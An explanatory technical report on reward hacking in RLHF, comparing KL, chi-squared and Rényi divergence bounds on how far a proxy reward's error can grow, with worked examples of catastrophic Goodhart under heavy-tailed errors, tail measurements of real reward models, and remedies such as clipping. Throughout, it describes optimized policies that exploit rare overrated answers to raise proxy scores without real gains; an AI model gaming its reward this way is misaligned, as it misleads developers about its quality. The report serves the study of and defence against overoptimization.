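# Chi-squared, Rényi and Hölder bounds on proxy error: limits that need only finite moments

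## Proxy error, density ratios and three ways to measure distance from a reference policy

Developers of language models rarely have a formula for the quality they want in a model's answers, so they optimize a proxy reward, a substitute that a computer can evaluate on any answer. The proxy is always somewhat wrong, and optimizing for high scores tends to select answers that it overrates, so the score can keep rising after real quality starts to fall. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimization. How bad it can get depends on how large the proxy's errors are on the answers the model gave before optimization, and on how far optimization has moved the model away from those answers. Different ways of measuring that distance give different guarantees.

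### The setting

Given a prompt such as "Explain why whales migrate" (an example from *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. This distribution is the reference policy P. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each action a probability, and here an action is a whole answer. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has people compare pairs of answers and trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which one they prefer. The reward model's score for an answer is the proxy reward U. Further training of the language model then raises the average of U and produces a new distribution over answers, the optimized policy Q. The same notation applies to methods that don't change the model's weights, such as best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from P and keeps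 the one with the highest U.

The developers care about the true reward V. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give as examples agreement with human preference, a proof that passes a checker, and code that passes its unit tests. The proxy error is the difference X = U − V. If a fluent answer about whales cites three invented studies and the reward model overrates it by 3 points, then X = 3 for that answer. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, attribute such errors to insufficient data and human biases, among other causes, and treat some error as unavoidable in a learned reward.

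Write E_P and E_Q for averages under the two policies. Since V = U − X,

E_Q[V] − E_P[V] = (E_Q[U] − E_P[U]) − (E_Q[X] − E_P[X]).

Developers can measure the first bracket, the gain in proxy reward. The second bracket is the part of that gain that is not a gain in true reward. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, reviews experiments in which the second eventually outgrows the first, so the true ("golden") reward deteriorates as the policy drifts from its reference.

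Nobody has checked the reward model on the answers that E_Q[X] averages over. Information about X usually comes from answers drawn from P, so Huang and colleagues measure the reward model's quality by its mean squared error on answers from the reference model, E_P[X²]. They grant that this may not be the tightest measure and that bounds built on it may be conservative. If the preference data came from some other model, the distribution on which the reward model was trained should take the place of P. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, a 2026 paper, measures distance from that training distribution.

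### The density ratio

An average under Q becomes an average under P once each answer carries the right weight. The weight is the density ratio w = dQ/dP, which for a single answer is just its probability under Q divided by its probability under P. An answer with w = 5 has become five times more likely. The average of w under P is always 1, and

E_Q[X] − E_P[X] = E_P[(w − 1)X].

So the average error grows only if w is large where X is large. Every bound on proxy error limits the product wX, using some fact about w and some fact about X.

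For a language model, w is easy to compute and can get large quickly. The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens (the word fragments that the model emits one at a time), so w is a product of token-level ratios. If each token of a 200-token answer becomes 2 percent more likely, the whole answer becomes about 52 times more likely. If Q can produce an answer that has probability zero under P, w is not finite for that answer, and all the distances below are infinite.

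### KL, chi-squared and Rényi divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log w under Q. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the variance of w under P, that is, E_P[w²] − 1. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is log E_P[w^α] divided by α − 1; write it D_α. Each of them is an average of some function of w, or in Rényi's case the logarithm of such an average, and one can take the average under either policy:

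| Distance of Q from P | Average under P | Average under Q | Charge under Q at w = 10 | Charge under Q at w = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | E_P[w log w] | E_Q[log w] | 2.3 | 9.2 |
| χ² | E_P[(w − 1)²] | E_Q[w − 1] | 9 | 9,999 |
| Rényi, order α | log E_P[w^α] / (α − 1) | log E_Q[w^(α−1)] / (α − 1) | 10^(α−1), inside the log | 10,000^(α−1), inside the log |

The last two columns hold the difference that matters. Laidlaw and colleagues describe it in terms of the log-ratio d = log w: KL charges d itself, which is linear, while χ² charges e^d, which is exponential. (Their formulas carry an extra e^(−d) in both cases. When Q can produce everything P can, that term averages to 1 under Q, so their two expressions exceed the standard divergences by 1 and 2.)

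A two-outcome example makes the definitions concrete. Suppose that answers to the whale prompt are either plain or showy, that the reference model gives P = (0.9, 0.1), and that optimization changes only the odds between the two classes, to Q = (0.5, 0.5). The ratios are 5/9 for plain answers and 5 for showy ones. Then

- KL = ½ log(5/9) + ½ log 5 ≈ 0.51
- χ² = 0.9 × (5/9)² + 0.1 × 5² − 1 ≈ 1.78
- D₂ = log(1 + 1.78) ≈ 1.02

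Of the 2.78 that makes up E_P[w²], the showy class supplies 2.5, although it holds only a tenth of the probability under P.

The measures differ much more when the change is rare and extreme. Suppose Q agrees with P except that one time in a hundred it emits a particular answer whose probability under P is one in a million. The ratio for that answer is about 10,000. KL is 0.08 nats, which in practice looks like a model that has hardly moved, while χ² is 100. Now suppose a second policy keeps only the top 1 percent of the reference model's answers by proxy score. Then w = 100 on every answer it keeps, so χ² = 99 and KL = log 100 ≈ 4.6. The two policies are about equally far from P by χ², but the second is more than fifty times as far by KL.

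In one direction there is a firm relation between the two. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average:

KL = E_Q[log w] ≤ log E_Q[w] = log(1 + χ²).

Equality holds exactly when w is constant over the answers Q produces, as with the top 1 percent. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, the standard reference on the subject, note that the Rényi divergence of such a conditioned distribution is the same at every order. Otherwise the left side is strictly smaller than the right. Nishiyama and Sason (2020), in *On Relations Between the Relative Entropy and χ²-Divergence, Generalizations and Applications*, show that for small shifts, with w close to 1 everywhere, the right side is about twice the left. (In the two-outcome example it is exactly twice, but only because Q is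 uniform.) The inequality means that a cap on χ² always implies a cap on KL, but a cap on KL does not imply a cap on χ². In the rare-answer example, making the answer even rarer under P while lowering its frequency under Q can shrink KL toward zero as χ² grows without limit.

The Rényi divergence of order α tends to KL as α falls to 1, equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio as α goes to infinity. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that it never decreases as the order rises. In the two-outcome example, it is 0.51 at order 1, 1.02 at order 2 and 1.27 at order 3, and it approaches log 5 ≈ 1.61 in the limit. For two Gaussians with equal variance whose means lie m standard deviations apart, their general formula reduces to D_α = αm²/2. At m = 3 that gives a KL of 4.5 and a χ² of about 8,100, so a chi-squared value in the thousands does not necessarily indicate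 an error.

### Conventions in the literature

Formulas from different papers do not always match, mostly because of constants, and the most common difference is a factor of ½. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) defines the chi-squared divergence as half the quantity used here, so the two-outcome example would have a value of 0.89 under that definition, and the inequality KL ≤ χ² becomes KL ≤ 2χ². Laidlaw and colleagues and Mroueh omit the ½. In one of the training objectives in Huang, Zhan and colleagues, the same symbol instead means the average of w under the optimized policy. Scaling a penalty or shifting it by a constant does not affect which policies an optimizer can reach once the penalty's strength is retuned, but these differences do matter when reading numerical values from a bound.

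The factor of one half also appears in the related α-divergences, defined as (E_P[w^α] − 1) / (α(α − 1)), which equal χ²/2 at order 2. *Tight Lower Bounds for α-Divergences Under Moment Constraints* (2021) gives the conversion to Rényi divergence as D_α = log(1 + α(α − 1)A) / (α − 1), where A is the α-divergence. *Variational Representations and Neural Network Estimation of Rényi Divergences* (2020) normalizes Rényi divergence differently, dividing by a further factor of α, which would turn the 1.02 above into 0.51.

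Reinforcement-learning theorists mostly use the term coverage. The coverage coefficient, or L1 concentrability, is the average of w under the policy of interest. It equals 1 + χ², which is 2.78 in the two-outcome example. Papers often compute it for a comparator, a good policy that the algorithm is meant to match, rather than for the trained policy. Van Erven and Harremoës, like Nishiyama and Sason, write P for the distribution that has moved and Q for the reference. This report uses the two letters the other way round.

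### Moments and tails of the error

Huang, Zhan and colleagues argue that χ² is special because its value determines how well the accuracy of a reward model trained under P carries over to a new policy. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that χ² appears only because theorists chose to measure reward error by its square, to which χ² is dual, and that without that choice there is "no a priori reason" to favour it. The second view seems more useful, because the distance worth limiting depends on what one knows about X under P, and that knowledge can be weaker or stronger.

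The weakest condition on the error X is a finite moment. The moment of order q is E_P[|X|^q], and the variance is the moment of order 2 taken about the mean. If a moment of some order is finite, so are all those of lower order. A much stronger condition is a finite moment-generating function, E_P[e^(tX)], for some t above 0. Because e^(tX) grows faster than every power of X, this expectation is finite only if large positive errors become rare at least exponentially fast.

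Kwa and colleagues call a distribution P heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0, e^(tx) · P(X > x) tends to infinity as x grows. The moment-generating function E_P[e^(tX)] is then infinite for every t > 0, because it is at least e^(tx) · P(X > x) for each x.

Two error distributions serve as running examples. A Gaussian error with mean 0 and variance σ² has finite moments of all orders and the moment-generating function e^(σ²t²/2). A Pareto error with index a and minimum 1 has P(X > x) = x^(−a) for x ≥ 1. Its moment of order q is a/(a − q) when q is below a, and infinite otherwise. With a = 3, the mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.75, but the third moment is infinite. With a = 1.5, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. The minimum of 1 means that the proxy overrates every answer by at least one point, which doesn't matter because adding a constant to all scores changes no ranking.

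The Gaussian and the Pareto with a = 3 both have finite variance, but the Pareto has a much heavier tail. An error more than ten standard deviations above the mean has a probability of about 10^(−23) under the Gaussian and about one in a thousand under the Pareto.

A deployed language model's error X is never strictly heavy-tailed, because a model with a finite context window can produce only finitely many answers, so X has a maximum. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and call an error effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it over its range. This definition is reasonable, because a bound whose constant is the largest error over all possible token strings would be useless. Most reward models also have no built-in limit on their output because, as Mroueh points out, they end in a linear layer. When Kwa and colleagues sampled scores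 from two open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case on random tokens. However, these scores were samples of U, whose tails are only indirect evidence about X.

For KL the standard tool is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. It is a change-of-measure bound, meaning that it limits an average under Q by a divergence and a property of the same quantity under P. In the form that Ohnishi and Honorio (2020), in *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities*, give, any function φ of the output satisfies

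E_Q[φ] ≤ KL + log E_P[e^φ].

Setting φ = t(X − E_P[X]) and dividing by t gives, for each t above 0, a limit on how much the average error can grow. For Gaussian error, the best choice of t yields σ√(2·KL), which is about one standard deviation in the two-outcome example. Mroueh obtains the same expression for any reward whose centred moment-generating function is no larger than a Gaussian's. For Pareto error, the last term is infinite for every t and every index a, so the inequality places no limit on the average error, even at a KL of 0.08.

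## Why a KL limit fails when error is heavy-tailed

When error is heavy-tailed, a policy can have arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference and still have arbitrarily large average error. Kwa and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 1 by constructing such policies. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives an infinite upper bound in this case, and no other inequality based on KL alone could give a finite one.

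### The construction

Suppose X is heavy-tailed under P with mean zero. Let c be roughly the desired rise in average error, let t be a threshold larger than c, and let p = P(X > t). The new policy Q gives outputs with error above t a total probability of c/t and scales down the probabilities of all other outputs to compensate. Relative probabilities within each group stay the same, so w equals c/(tp) above the threshold and (1 − c/t)/(1 − p) below it.

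The change moves a mass of c/t − p across the threshold, so the average error rises by

(c/t − p) × (E_P[X | X > t] − E_P[X | X ≤ t]).

The average above the threshold is more than t and the average below it is at most zero, so the rise is more than c − tp. Since X has a finite mean, tp goes to zero as t grows, so the rise is at least c in the limit.

The KL of this policy is

(c/t) log(c/(tp)) + (1 − c/t) log((1 − c/t)/(1 − p)).

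The term for ordinary outputs vanishes as t grows. The term for extreme outputs is at most (c/t) log(1/p), because c/t is below 1. The next step is the first to use the heavy tail. By definition, for any s > 0, e^(st)·p eventually exceeds 1, so log(1/p) < st and this term is below cs. Since s can be arbitrarily small, the KL tends to zero. Since c was arbitrary, the average error can be arbitrarily large.

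The KL divergence needed for a rise of c, about (c/t) log(1/p), depends on the tail. For an exponential tail, P(X > t) = e^(−t), it is about c nats however large the threshold t is. For a standard Gaussian, log(1/p) is about t²/2, so the required divergence is about ct/2, which grows with t. For P(X > t) = e^(−√t), the required divergence is c/√t, which goes to zero as t grows. This last distribution has finite moments of every order, so finite moments alone do not ensure that a KL limit bounds the error.

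*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this failure for selecting among n draws from such a distribution. The selector takes the largest draw with probability c/log n and a random one otherwise. As n grows, the KL-based information between the choice and the draws stays bounded, but when the tail is e^(−√t), the expected value of the chosen draw grows at least as fast as log n.

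### The Pareto example in numbers

Under P, a Pareto error with index 3 exceeds 10^6 with probability 10^(−18). (Its mean is not zero, but this changes nothing important.) Suppose Q raises that probability to 3.1 × 10^(−4), or about one answer in 3,200. The average error among those answers is 1.5 million, so the overall average rises by about 465. The KL is only 0.010 nats, which is 3.1 × 10^(−4) × log(3.1 × 10^14) minus a small correction for the other answers. If the error were Gaussian with the same variance, the average could rise by at most 0.12 at that KL.

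Keeping c at 310 and moving the threshold gives:

| Threshold t | P(X > t) | Q(X > t) | Rise in average error | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 10^(−12) | 0.031 | 465 | 0.72 | about 10^9 |
| 10^6 | 10^(−18) | 0.00031 | 465 | 0.010 | about 10^11 |
| 10^9 | 10^(−27) | 0.00000031 | 465 | 0.000014 | about 10^14 |

When the same gain comes from rarer events, it requires less KL divergence but more χ² divergence, and it is harder to notice. Someone who read a thousand answers from the policy in the middle row would probably see nothing unusual.

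### What happens to the true reward

So far Q has been a distribution over whole outputs, but a language model picks one token at a time. Kwa and colleagues extend the result to this case in Theorem 3. Because a language model only appends tokens and the reward depends only on the finished text, one can reweight whole answers by a factor that depends only on their reward, then compute each next-token probability from the reweighted distribution. Answers with equal reward keep their relative probabilities, so the KL between the two distributions over answers equals the KL between the two distributions of reward. Therefore, if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model and has a finite mean, then for any M and any ε > 0, some token-level policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL below ε.

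Theorem 2 shows that if a quantity is light-tailed under P, a limit on KL also limits its average under Q, and the average returns to its reference value as the KL goes to zero. When the true reward V is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can therefore get arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no gain in V. In the example, the error adds 465 points to the proxy at a KL of 0.010. If V is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, its average can change by at most 0.14 at that KL.

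Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a forum post that preceded the paper, objected that a policy no better than the one you started with isn't a catastrophe. The reply was that the phrase echoes "catastrophic forgetting" in machine learning, and that a developer whose alignment training leaves the model no more aligned than its base has a bad outcome. If V is also heavy-tailed, we can't conclude anything about either part from a KL limit. The author answered "It could be anything" to a question about that case in the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, another early post in the series.

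### Light tails and the independence assumption

Theorem 4 gives a hopeful result for the case where X and V are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit. If training maximizes the usual penalized objective, E_Q[U] − β·KL, then the average true reward of the best policy goes to infinity as the penalty weight β goes to zero.

If the error X and the true reward V are independent Gaussians, optimizing the proxy U = X + V still improves the true reward. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability by e^(U/β), up to normalization. This factor splits into e^(X/β) and e^(V/β), and because X and V are independent, the second part raises the average of V regardless of the error. With variances σ_X² and σ_V², the average of V rises by σ_V²/β and the average error by σ_X²/β. The proxy therefore overstates the improvement by σ_X²/β, which grows as β shrinks.

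Independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues say that it "seems to be violated in practice" and that the obvious ways of weakening it make the claim false. In their counterexample, V is standard normal, and X is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of V. But as selection pushes U higher, nearly all the selected answers are of middling quality, because only those can have large errors. The paper gives the limiting average of V as 0, while the calculation gives 1, the top of the interval. Either way, the true reward stops improving. It would have grown without limit if the error had variance 4 at every level of V, so a proxy that is perfectly accurate on excellent answers does worse here than one that is noisy everywhere.

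Error and true reward seem likely to be dependent in practice. Another commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* points out that a proxy typically works in the ordinary situations that motivated it and fails elsewhere. For example, smiling faces indicate happy people until the world contains far more imitation faces than people. In experiments published in 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimizing small reward models eventually lowers true reward, which Theorem 4 seems to rule out if the models' errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think dependence explains the discrepancy. If they are right, a light tail is necessary for a KL limit to be safe but does not guarantee that optimization helps.

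### The tails of actual reward models

Whether Theorem 1 matters for RLHF depends on how heavy the tails are. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. They then compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions on quantile plots and computed the Hill estimator, which stabilizes if the tail is close to that of a Pareto distribution.

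Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's text were roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret, with a tail heavier than normal, one outlier, and a Hill estimate near 0.20 at the high end. If that estimate is the reciprocal of the tail index, as is conventional, the index is about 5 and the variance is still finite. A separate search for inputs with extreme scores found nothing that a low-KL policy could exploit. Using the best input one time in a hundred would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

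More recent measurements point the same way:

- *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) fitted scores for 1,024 answers per prompt and found mixtures of two normal distributions, with the same pattern in three reward models.
- Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, drew 5,000 scores for each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem, using Skywork-Reward-V2. The bulk of the scores was irregular but the upper tail was close to Gaussian.
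- *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) scored 8,192 answers to each of four prompts with the model that served as its true reward. The scores were not Gaussian, but the skew was negative on every prompt (−0.75 to −0.22), so the longer tail was on the harmless low side.

Almost all of this concerns U, not X. Kwa and colleagues take a light-tailed U as strong evidence that X is light-tailed too, since otherwise heavy tails in X and V would have to cancel, and this seems reasonable. The error can be observed more directly on problems with checkable answers, because V then takes only two values and scores among wrong answers vary only because of the error. *BEACON* (2025) plots scores from a Nemotron reward model separately for right and wrong answers, and both sets are roughly normal, with occasional outliers at the low end.

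*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives less reassuring evidence from 2,878 problem-model pairs, with 10,000 answers each. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often had larger variance, so wrong answers may dominate the highest scores. Theorem 4 fails under this kind of dependence, where errors are larger on worse answers, even without a heavy tail.

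All these samples are also too small to show the far tail. A sample of 16,000 answers can reveal events of probability around 1 in 10,000, but the Pareto example depends on an event of probability 10^(−18). Even the visible part of a tail is easy to misread. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated the tail index of toxicity scores, where a positive value means a heavy tail. With 2,000 prompts, the estimate rose from 0.69 to 0.97 after Zhou added noise to a model's inputs, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was only 0.009. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues fitted no parametric tail model and ran no stability check, though their conclusion agrees with Zhou's own results after correction.

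Later reward signals may have heavier tails. Kwa and colleagues expect this where reward comes from open-ended, real-world outcomes, and financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed.

### Would training find such a policy?

Theorem 1 proves that bad policies exist near the reference, but not that training would find one. Kwa and colleagues concede this and think the outcome depends on training dynamics. Under a KL penalty, they think the reward and the KL are more likely to grow together, and V may grow too. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* adds that a model has to produce the extreme answers during training to learn from them, and that rewards large enough to change the policy would stand out as outliers. The author accepted the point and changed "impossible" to "difficult" in a sentence about detecting a bad policy from its actions, but still worried about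 future training methods that optimize better or whose rewards people cannot inspect.

The objection is a good one against the example with 10^6. A training run that samples from the reference would need about 10^18 answers to find one error that large. A run of a few million answers can find errors above 100, which have probability one in a million. Raising that probability to 1 percent gives a KL of 0.08 and a χ² of 100, the same as the rare-answer policy described earlier, and increases the average error by about 1.5. That is over four times what a Gaussian error of equal variance would allow, but far less than 465. But training samples from the policy as it changes, so it could reach larger errors in stages, and how much larger is an empirical question.

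Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning against a small proxy reward model, using a stronger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They made the tail heavy by raising the absolute value of each proxy score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking of answers. With a KL penalty, the proxy reward kept rising while the stand-in reward rose and then collapsed. Their Rényi penalties avoided the collapse. They saw the same contrast in a second experiment, where the heavy tail came from weaknesses in the reward model itself.

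This shows that training on a heavy-tailed proxy can go badly under a KL penalty. It does not show that training reaches the policies of Theorem 1, because the collapse came as the KL grew, whereas the KL of those policies vanishes. The comparison also isn't quite even, because the penalty weight stayed at 1 throughout. Inflating the large scores therefore weakened the KL penalty relative to the reward, and a Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is at least as large as the KL at the same policy.

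Kwa and colleagues give two further arguments that do not depend on finding a strange policy by luck. The first is a toy model of training with a fixed KL budget, in which a policy can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how severe each exploit is. Once the average proxy reward is large, the policy does better to make its exploits more severe by giving up some quality than by exploiting less often. They therefore expect quality to fall back to about the reference level, though they present this as likely, not proven. The second is a theorem about a very simple form of optimization, keeping only the outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If X and V are independent and X has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average V of the outputs kept returns to its reference value as the threshold rises, although the KL also grows.

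### Finite outputs and clipped rewards

A real model's error has a maximum, so the limit in Theorem 1 never strictly applies to it. But this helps only if the maximum is small. If the Pareto errors in the example stopped at 2 million, the policy with a KL of 0.010 would still raise the average error by about 400.

Developers can impose a small maximum by clipping the reward, and Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. If a score always lies in a range of width R, its average can move by at most R√(KL/2). If scores are clipped to between −10 and 10, the average can rise by at most 1.4 at a KL of 0.010.

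Clipping the reward is probably the easiest fix for many reward models, since their scores have no natural scale and nobody needs the extreme values. Researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1. Clipping works less well when the large values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. Clipping its rewards introduces a new error, because the agent then has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

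Clipping also doesn't prevent ordinary overoptimization. In the Pareto example, one answer in a thousand has an error above 10. If true rewards are small by comparison, a policy that produces only those answers gets close to the maximum clipped score at a KL of 6.9 nats, regardless of the answers' quality.

*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* mentions another remedy, which is to cap how much more likely any action can become, without changing the reward. In the construction behind Theorem 1, the density ratio w on the extreme outputs is c/(tp), or 3.1 × 10^14 in the example. This ratio has to keep growing for the KL to vanish, so any fixed cap on w blocks the construction.

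## The variance bound from chi-squared divergence

A limit on χ² rules out the policies used in Theorem 1 because χ² grows with the square of the density ratio. If the error has finite variance under the reference policy, a limit on χ² also limits how far the average error can rise, whatever the shape of the tail.

### Derivation

Write μ for the average error E_P[X] and σ² for its variance under P. The density ratio w averages 1 under P, so w − 1 averages zero, and subtracting the constant μ from X leaves the earlier identity unchanged:

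E_Q[X] − E_P[X] = E_P[(w − 1)(X − μ)].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. The root mean square of w − 1 under P is √χ², by the definition of χ², and that of X − μ is σ. Therefore

|E_Q[X] − E_P[X]| ≤ σ√χ².

In the two-outcome example, suppose the reward model overrates showy answers by 3 points and scores plain ones correctly. The average error is 0.3 under P and 1.5 under Q, a rise of 1.2. The standard deviation under P is 0.9 and χ² is 1.78, so the bound is 0.9 × √1.78 = 1.2, exactly equal to the rise.

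For the Pareto error with index 3, σ is about 0.87, so at χ² = 100 the average error can rise by at most 8.7. The inequality also gives the minimum χ² for a given rise. A rise of 465 requires a χ² of at least 288,000, however rare the answers the policy exploits. The policy that produced this rise at a KL of 0.010 had a χ² of about 10^11.

The bound requires the error to have finite variance. If errors follow a Pareto distribution with index 1.5, their variance is infinite, and a policy can use its whole χ² budget to raise the probability of errors above a threshold t to about √χ² · t^(−0.75). Those errors average 3t, so the mean error rises by about 3√χ² · t^0.25, which grows without limit as t increases. Even at χ² = 0.01, a threshold of 10^12 gives a rise of about 300.

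### Hammersley, Chapman and Robbins

Statisticians have used this inequality since about 1950, for a different purpose. In their setting X is an estimator, a formula that turns data into a guess at an unknown parameter θ. P is the distribution of the data when the parameter is θ, and Q is the distribution when it is some other value θ′. An unbiased estimator is correct on average for every parameter value, so its mean has to move from θ to θ′ when the data distribution moves from P to Q. The variance then has a floor:

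Var_P(X) ≥ (θ′ − θ)² / χ².

Hammersley derived a bound of this kind in 1950 for estimating the mean of a normal distribution when that mean is known to be an integer, a problem Khan (2003) revisits in *A Note on Hammersley's Inequality for Estimating the Normal Integer Mean*. The usual lower bound on an estimator's variance, the Cramér–Rao bound, requires differentiating with respect to the parameter, which is impossible when the parameter takes only integer values. Chapman and Robbins (1951), in *Minimum Variance Estimation Without Regularity Assumptions*, gave a bound that needs no derivatives and is always at least as strong as Cramér–Rao. It is now called the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins bound. The Indian Institute of Science lecture notes *Large sample asymptotic* recover Cramér–Rao from it by letting θ′ approach θ, where χ² is approximately the squared distance times the Fisher information.

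Both original papers dealt with unbiased estimators, but the inequality holds for any function of the data with finite variance, because every estimator is an unbiased estimator of its own expectation (Low, 2010, *Chi-square lower bounds*). It therefore applies to a reward model's error X, even though X isn't an estimate of anything. Nishiyama (2019), in *A New Lower Bound for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Based on Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins Bound*, proves this general case in a few lines and reads the result both as a lower bound on the variance and as a lower bound on χ². In the safety setting, the variance under P is fixed and training keeps χ² below some value, so the same inequality bounds the unknown shift in the mean.

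Hammersley's own problem, estimating the integer mean of a normal distribution, shows how loose the bound can be. With ten observations of variance 1, his lower bound on the variance of an unbiased estimator is 1/(e^10 − 1), or about 0.000045, while rounding the sample average to the nearest integer gives an estimator with a variance of about 0.114. Khan proves that no unbiased estimator reaches the lower bound, raises it by a factor of nearly two, and traces the gap to a weak inequality in the Cauchy–Schwarz step. In the safety reading, with σ² = 0.114 and a χ² of about 22,000, the bound allows the average to move by 50, but it actually moves by 1.

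### Centred, uncentred and additive forms

The literature contains three inequalities that look alike, and Ohnishi and Honorio list them all in one table. As limits on the average error under Q, they are:

- centred: μ + σ√χ²
- uncentred: √((1 + χ²) · E_P[X²])
- additive: μ + χ² + σ²/4

For the Pareto error with index 3, which has a mean of 1.5, they give quite different numbers:

| χ² | Centred | Uncentred | Additive |
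|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.59 | 1.74 | 1.70 |
| 1 | 2.37 | 2.45 | 2.69 |
| 100 | 10.2 | 17.4 | 101.7 |

The uncentred form comes from applying Cauchy–Schwarz to E_P[wX] without first subtracting the mean. It is never smaller than the centred form. At χ² = 0, when the policy hasn't moved, it gives an upper bound of 1.73 on an average known to be 1.5. It also depends on the zero point of the scores. If the reward model overrated every answer by a further 10 points, no ranking would change. At χ² = 100, the centred limit on the rise would stay at 8.7, but the uncentred form would allow a rise of 104.

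The uncentred form is still useful because it remains valid with |X| in place of X, so it bounds the average size of the error as well as the average error. It depends on the error only through the mean squared error under P, which Huang and colleagues use to measure the quality of a reward model. Its other factor, 1 + χ², is the coverage coefficient.

Low obtains the centred form from the uncentred one. For any constant λ, applying the uncentred form to X − λ gives

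E_Q[X] ≤ λ + √(1 + χ²) · √(σ² + (μ − λ)²).

The right side is smallest at λ = μ − σ/√χ², where it equals μ + σ√χ², so the centred bound is the uncentred bound with the best choice of zero point.

The additive form has a different defect, which is that it depends on the units of the score. It adds χ², which has no units, to a mean in points and a variance in squared points, so changing from a 10-point scale to a 100-point scale changes what it permits. To remove this dependence, apply it to sX for some s above 0 and divide by s:

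E_Q[X] − E_P[X] ≤ χ²/s + sσ²/4.

The first term falls as s grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at s = 2√χ²/σ. Each term is then σ√χ²/2, so the total is σ√χ², which is the centred bound again. In the last row of the table, the best s is about 23. Multiplying all the scores by 23, applying the additive form and dividing the resulting limit by 23 gives 10.2 instead of 101.7.

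Ohnishi and Honorio also give an additive inequality with E_P[X²]/4 in place of σ²/4, which makes the bound weaker by a quarter of the squared mean. In the rest of this report, "the variance bound" means the centred form.

### When the bound is exact

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality becomes an equality only when its two factors are proportional. The variance bound is therefore exact, for a rise in error, only if

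w = 1 + √χ² · (X − μ)/σ.

This policy reweights answers linearly, changing each answer's relative probability in proportion to how far its error lies from the mean. The corresponding policy for a KL limit multiplies probabilities by e^(tX), and no such policy exists when the error is heavy-tailed. The average error under a linear reweighting involves only E_P[X²], so a finite variance is enough.

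Real policies fail the equality condition in two ways. First, w may vary between answers that have the same error. A policy that switches from American to British spelling has a very large χ² relative to its reference and perhaps no change in average error. The proof in the IISc notes makes this precise with the data-processing inequality, by which replacing each outcome with a function of it cannot increase a divergence. Replacing each answer with its error gives two distributions of X, one under each policy, and the bound holds with the χ² between them, which can be far smaller than the χ² between the distributions over answers.

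The second is that probabilities cannot be negative. The linear formula gives w < 0 for any answer whose error is more than σ/√χ² below the mean, so the exact policy exists only if there are no such answers. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) derives this condition for reweightings of a finite list of numbers. At χ² = 100, no error can be more than a tenth of a standard deviation below the mean. The Pareto error with index 3 has a minimum 0.5 below its mean, which is 0.58 standard deviations, so the bound is exact up to χ² = 3 and too loose beyond that. A Gaussian error has no minimum, so the bound is never exact for it.

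For an error with a bounded range, the condition always holds once χ² is small enough. If σ = 1 and the lowest error is 10 below the mean, the bound is exact up to χ² = 0.01. The 2016 paper also proves that, for a variable with range M, the true maximum rise falls short of σ√χ² by at most Mχ². Duchi and Namkoong wanted to penalize the variance of a model's losses, which is hard to minimize directly. They focused on small χ² because the worst case over a small χ² ball is a convex substitute for that penalty.

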